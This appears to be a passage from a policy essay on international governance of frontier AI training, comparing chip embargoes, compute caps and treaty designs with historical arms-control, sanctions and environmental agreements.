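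The population requirement is harder to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada together have about 29% of world GDP but only 9% of the world's people. They would need India or several other large developing countries to join, and the governments of those countries are the most likely to suspect that limits would hold them back. The 20 countries that first signed the Finland–Norway statement have roughly 15% of world GDP and 6% of the population, and they agreed to much less.

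A united coalition could greatly slow an American training programme by embargoing chips. World AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so if the United States expected to keep that pace but received no new chips for a year, it would end the year with less than a third of the compute it had planned. But it would still have some 12 million H100-equivalents, enough for twelve simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP, so the embargo would not prevent a dangerous run.

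The coalition would have less to withhold from China, which already does without the best chips and chipmaking machines, though foreign memory, older lithography machines and maintenance still matter to its chipmakers. An embargo on both countries would therefore hurt the United States more and might give China the lead. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are unlikely to want that, and American diplomats would use the risk to argue against an embargo.

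Washington also has many ways to retaliate. Brookings mentions licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs and pressure through security alliances. It also describes a letter, first reported by Reuters in August, that the State Department drafted to tell partners that signing Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent, but its wording could cover a middle-power coalition as easily as China's organisation in Shanghai. The United States could also offer one member an exemption, and the Netherlands or South Korea, which would lose the most, would have the strongest reason to take it. Heavy penalties for leaving might keep members in, but would also make countries slower to join.

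The Arab oil embargo of 1973 is a useful comparison for a chip embargo. Arab producers cut off oil to the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. European governments and Japan moved towards the Arab position within weeks. The United States worked harder on ceasefire diplomacy but kept supporting Israel. The producers lifted their embargo on the United States in March 1974 without achieving their main aims, and consumer countries then founded the International Energy Agency to protect themselves against future embargoes. A chip embargo might also win diplomatic attention quickly and encourage Washington to build more of the supply chain at home.

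Smaller states have sometimes influenced great powers without coercing them. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, but for many years it hardly used them. That influence can fade when states feel threatened. Washington began sending landmines to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the September statement on AI, have left the treaty because of Russia.

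### Equal votes and unequal responsibility

Defenders of great-power control reply that rules have to come from the states that can carry them out. If countries without frontier developers can outvote those that have them, they will adopt limits that place no burden on themselves, and the outvoted countries will ignore those limits. In December 1974, for example, developing countries in the General Assembly passed a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6. The United States, Britain and West Germany voted against it, and it did little to change the world economy.

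Scher and colleagues expect that any states that later join their two-member council would have significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". That standard could admit the Netherlands or South Korea, but probably not Kenya, however much Kenyans might suffer if something went wrong.

The argument from responsibility is convincing for a cap on American and Chinese training, because a majority vote cannot make either country obey one. It is much weaker for decisions that other states have to carry out themselves. Kenya, for example, would have to register the data centres on its territory, admit inspectors to them and report incidents there. If it had no vote on those duties or on how members divided the benefits, the great powers would be asking it to take responsibility without a say, even though they object to equal votes for separating the two.

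## Starting with a small group and bringing it into the UN later

Governments can divide a host's five jobs among several bodies, which partly avoids the choice between a vote of all states and a deal between two. Usually a few powerful states settle the main terms and then take them to the UN, which spreads them to other countries. Governments have also started with a UN treaty on principles and negotiated limits afterwards.

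| Agreement | Who wrote the limits | Who inspects | Who finds a breach | Who responds | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Each state, with its own instruments | Each state for itself | Each state, by leaving | Each state |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States and Soviet Union, with changes from others | IAEA | IAEA board | Security Council and individual states | IAEA members |
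| Iran deal, 2015 | The permanent five, Germany, the EU and Iran | IAEA | Any state in the deal could allege one | Security Council, through sanctions that returned by default | IAEA members |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A UN conference, after a framework convention | Members report their own figures | Meeting of all members | The same meeting, with aid, warnings or loss of privileges | Members, with a fund from rich countries |

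### Three powers and the 1963 test ban

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites on Soviet territory. The Soviets offered at most three.

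In July 1963 the three governments avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Their negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and took ten days to agree to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, other states could sign from 8 August, and it took effect on 10 October. More than 100 countries had signed by the end of the year. The General Assembly had for years called for an end to testing, but it only welcomed this treaty afterwards.

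Each founder kept a copy for other governments to sign, so a government that Washington and London did not recognise could sign in Moscow, as East Germany did. This arrangement would not be enough to bring Taiwan into an AI treaty, because neither Washington nor Beijing recognises it as a state.

The founders also kept control of the text, since an amendment needs a majority of members that includes all three of them. In January 1991 the members held a conference on extending the ban to underground tests, but the extension failed because the United States and Britain opposed it. France and China never joined. China saw the treaty as an attempt to keep it from getting the bomb, and tested its first one in October 1964.

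The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed the arms race, since the United States carried out about twice as many tests after it as before. A similar AI agreement would restrict only what each power can see from outside, such as new data centres above a certain electrical capacity. The United States and China could sign it without admitting inspectors, but developers could avoid the limit by spreading a training run over smaller sites, much as weapons designers moved their tests underground.

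### From matching drafts to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to an 18-nation disarmament committee in August 1967. They left the article on inspections blank because they still disagreed about whether Western Europe's nuclear agency could inspect its own members. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* recounts that the committee and the General Assembly agreed on the final text ten months later. The Assembly voted 95 to 4, with 21 abstentions. States could sign from 1 July 1968, and the treaty took effect on 5 March 1970.

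Other countries used those ten months to change the text. The 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and pressure from states without nuclear weapons made it a duty. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the negotiations, concludes that cooperation between the superpowers was necessary for the treaty but not sufficient. The superpowers also needed wide international support to make it legitimate, which gave other countries bargaining power. But those countries could not change who counted as a nuclear power. *The Nuclear Club* describes how that status was limited to five countries, with a cutoff date of 1 January 1967.

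In their 2015 article *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain why two rivals enforced such a treaty together. Most states have to comply voluntarily, because policing all of them would be too great a burden. A few will want the bomb anyway, and the superpowers have to coerce them jointly. If only one did so, it would carry the whole burden and its rival could take advantage. Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to the superpowers' early experience with allies that became harder to manage once they had nuclear weapons. They tested the theory on data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

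The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts Coe and Vaynman's account of the motive. In H-Diplo's *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), he argues that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that both superpowers changed course once each could destroy the other. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Washington and Beijing might cooperate on AI after a partner causes trouble with a powerful model. If Nuti is right, they probably won't cooperate until each feels exposed to the other's AI. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) warns that great-power competition is now eroding the nuclear regime.

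The superpowers also made separate deals with particular countries. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the plant. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why such deals make sense alongside a treaty. A treaty offers everyone the same terms, so terms generous enough to persuade a reluctant state give the others more than was needed to persuade them.

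Suppose 100 states would join an AI treaty for benefits worth 1 each, and ten more would join for 5 each. Attracting all 110 with the same offer means giving each state 5, or 550 in total. Offering every state 1 and the ten an extra 4 each takes 150, plus the trouble of negotiating ten deals. If one more state wanted 200, leaving it out and penalising it might take less than meeting its demand.

Verdier's model treats the nuclear powers as a single player, which is a large simplification for AI. If the United States promised chips to a Gulf state in return for joining the regime, it would also win an ally against China. The United States and China would have to agree on which side deals each could offer.

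### The Iran deal and the snapback clause

The 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Six days after negotiators finished, the Security Council unanimously endorsed it in Resolution 2231. New Zealand's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, said the resolution gave the agreement legal force and extended its obligations to the wider UN membership, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

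Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The resolution therefore included a procedure that diplomats call snapback:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". It does not have to prove the charge.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
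3. Any permanent member can veto this draft.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

A permanent member's veto would restore sanctions under this procedure, rather than prevent them as it normally does. The Council could decide otherwise before the deadline, but a permanent member could veto that decision too. The complaining state could stop the process by reporting that the other side had fixed the problem. The resolution would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless sanctions had returned by then.

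Another clause let routine business proceed without the usual Council vote. A joint commission of the deal's members reviewed certain nuclear sales to Iran, and its recommendations counted as approved unless the Council rejected them within five working days. A compute treaty could let a technical committee revise the training threshold in the same way. The council could overrule a revision but could not delay it by failing to act.

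The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected, mostly because they thought it had lost the right, and nearly every government ignored its announcement that the sanctions were back.

France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, began the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later only four members supported a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran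 sanctions fails at UN* (2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September.

Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. They argue that the three European states had no standing to use the clause, and that Resolution 2231 and all the sanctions expired that October. They could not remove the sanctions by a vote, but they could stop the Council from administering them. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how they blocked the sanctions committee's report, opposed updates to its list of targets and rejected the candidates for its panel of experts. The dispute spread to unrelated work, and by August the Council had not agreed on chairs for its 2026 committees, the longest such delay in its history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

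In September Britain called for the prompt appointment of a chair and experts. Russia's envoy, Vasily Nebenzya, replied that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", as quoted in The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September an American draft to extend the experts' mandate got 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The panel had no members at the time, and the veto removed the legal basis for appointing any.

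Snapback therefore protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the committee and experts meant to oversee them. A better clause would have kept those in place by default too, but it could not have made Russia and China enforce sanctions they considered void. In the earlier condition for obedience, snapback raised q, the chance that some penalty follows a breach, but C, the cost of the penalty, is smaller when two large economies ignore it.

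### Whether a frontier state would accept snapback against itself

The permanent five accepted snapback for Iran, but they wrote into the resolution that the deal set no precedent for any other state. The closest equivalent great powers have accepted against themselves is probably the WTO's rule that trade rulings take effect by default, but the United States later disabled that rule.

A direct copy for AI would let either China or the United States accuse the other of a secret training run and bring penalties into force 30 days later, without proof. Neither is likely to agree to that, and 30 days is also long enough for the accused country to finish the run.

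A narrower clause might be acceptable. It could require inspectors to find a breach before the countdown starts, allow only a few days for a vote, and restore only measures that the complaining power could impose anyway. The United States could bring back chip controls that it had relaxed under the treaty, and China could bring back limits on rare earths. The two governments did something similar in late 2025, when each suspended a trade restriction for a year. The clause would give neither side much new power, but both would know in advance which measures could return after a breach. If Washington never relaxed its controls, China would face no comparable penalty.

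### Principles first and limits later

Under a framework convention, governments would go to the UN from the start. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar reports that Balakrishnan also wanted an institution to do for AI some of what the ITU does for telecommunications standards and the IAEA does for nuclear safety. President Erdoğan of Turkey called for a common legal framework in his speech. Singapore has not published a draft of the convention.

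Academics had already written more detailed versions. One is the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that Scholefield and colleagues review. It would move development above a "tolerable" level of risk to a joint international laboratory, and prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety methods existed. It describes both levels in words, without giving amounts of computing. Treaty proposals that give numbers would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Negotiators of the first protocol would have to settle that disagreement.

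The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but exempts national security, so it offers little help with military or secret training runs.

The climate treaties show how slow this route can be. Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. In 1997 they agreed on binding cuts for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect only in 2005. The United States never ratified the protocol, and China had no binding target under it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were over 60% higher in 2024 than in 1992.

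Governments agreed on the ozone treaties much faster. They signed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985 that set no limits on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and took effect in January 1989. It restricted trade in the chemicals it controlled with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out costly. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

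AI has a small number of leading developers and chip suppliers, just as a small number of companies made ozone-depleting chemicals. But frontier developers have no substitute to sell if they stop training better models, and governments see more at stake in AI than they did in refrigerants. Even the ozone timetable might be too slow, because world AI compute would grow about twentyfold at its recent rate in the 30 months that separated the Vienna Convention from the Montreal Protocol.

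### Several linked bodies without a head

Governments may never choose a single order, and could end up with many bodies that each do part of the work, which political scientists call a regime complex. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect one for AI. They describe the one for climate, which includes the UN treaties, scientific panels, development banks, the G20, networks of cities and groups of private lenders, none with authority over the others.

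Klein and Patrick see three advantages in dividing AI governance among several bodies. Different bodies can work on science, access and military uses at the same time. Each can have the membership that suits its subject, so a small group can move ahead where a universal one would stall. Governments can also start with voluntary rules and skip years of treaty negotiation. But such a system can leave gaps and duplicate work, and governments can choose whichever body suits them or create a rival. Klein and Patrick regard the governance of cyberspace as a warning of how far great-power disputes can fragment a field.

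By late 2026 several separate bodies and forums already dealt with AI, including the UN's Panel and Dialogue, the network of safety institutes, Pax Silica, the Shanghai organisation and the US–China talks. They can share incident reports and testing methods without a central authority. A training cap requires closer coordination. If two bodies set different thresholds, developers will prefer the higher one, and if two bodies inspect the same data centre and disagree, the host government will cite the report that suits it better.

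### One combined design

A workable combination might begin with two powers and move step by step towards the UN:

| Job | At the start | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | The United States and China agree a cap | A council of about 20 states; the cap falls each year by default, and raising it needs both powers' consent |
| Inspect | Each power sends teams to the other's largest data centres | An agency linked to the UN inspects everywhere, with both powers' teams present at the largest sites |
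| Find a breach | Each power judges for itself | The agency publishes the facts, and the council votes without the accused state |
| Respond | Either power can resume unrestricted training | The same between the two powers; chip suppliers stop sales to other violators, with a Security Council order if possible |
| Pay | Each power pays for its own teams | A yearly fee for each registered chip |

Even a small fee of $10 a year for each of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would raise $171 million, roughly a third of the IAEA's regular budget. About $123 million would come from chips in the United States, so Congress could cripple the agency by refusing to collect the fee.

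The United States and China would propose identical draft treaties, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1967, and leave some articles open. Other governments would have six months to write the rules on benefits, council seats and inspections in smaller countries. A preparatory commission could begin registering chips before the treaty took effect, as the test-ban commission in Vienna did with its monitoring network. Later, the Security Council could order states outside the treaty to register large clusters and license chip exports. The United States and China could each veto such an order, but they would have little reason to, because they would already be following the same rules.

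The founders might refuse to hand over control. The three powers behind the 1963 test ban could block any amendment to it, and 27 years later two of them did. In July 2026 Sam Altman proposed a forum on advanced AI led by the United States. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) think this would be better than nothing, but they want an international agency because they don't think a few companies or powerful states should decide the technology's future. A treaty could borrow from snapback and give the council its powers on a fixed date unless both founders voted to postpone. One founder could then not stop the handover by doing nothing, though the two could still agree to postpone it, and either could leave.

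Outsiders might reject terms they did not write, as France and China did with the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and India did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The most important outsiders for this design are the chip suppliers, because without them the founders could not penalize third countries. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to join the negotiations as soon as the first drafts were public, and Taiwan would need a separate arrangement like the one it has with the IAEA. Some other states would sign in exchange for technical help, while a few would hold out for side deals. A government that wanted its own frontier developer might refuse any offer the founders could make.

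Technology could also advance too quickly for this sequence to keep up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 30 months to go from matching drafts to legal force. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 6 × 10^25 in that time to keep the same models out of reach. A run of that size would take about 64,000 H100s running for a month, and intelligence agencies could probably still find such a cluster. If the process took five years, the cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24, which some 4,000 H100s could reach in a month. The agency would then start with a limit that violators could break in data centres too small to find reliably from outside. States can shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally before they ratify it, as they did with the main world trade agreement from 1948 until the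 WTO replaced it.
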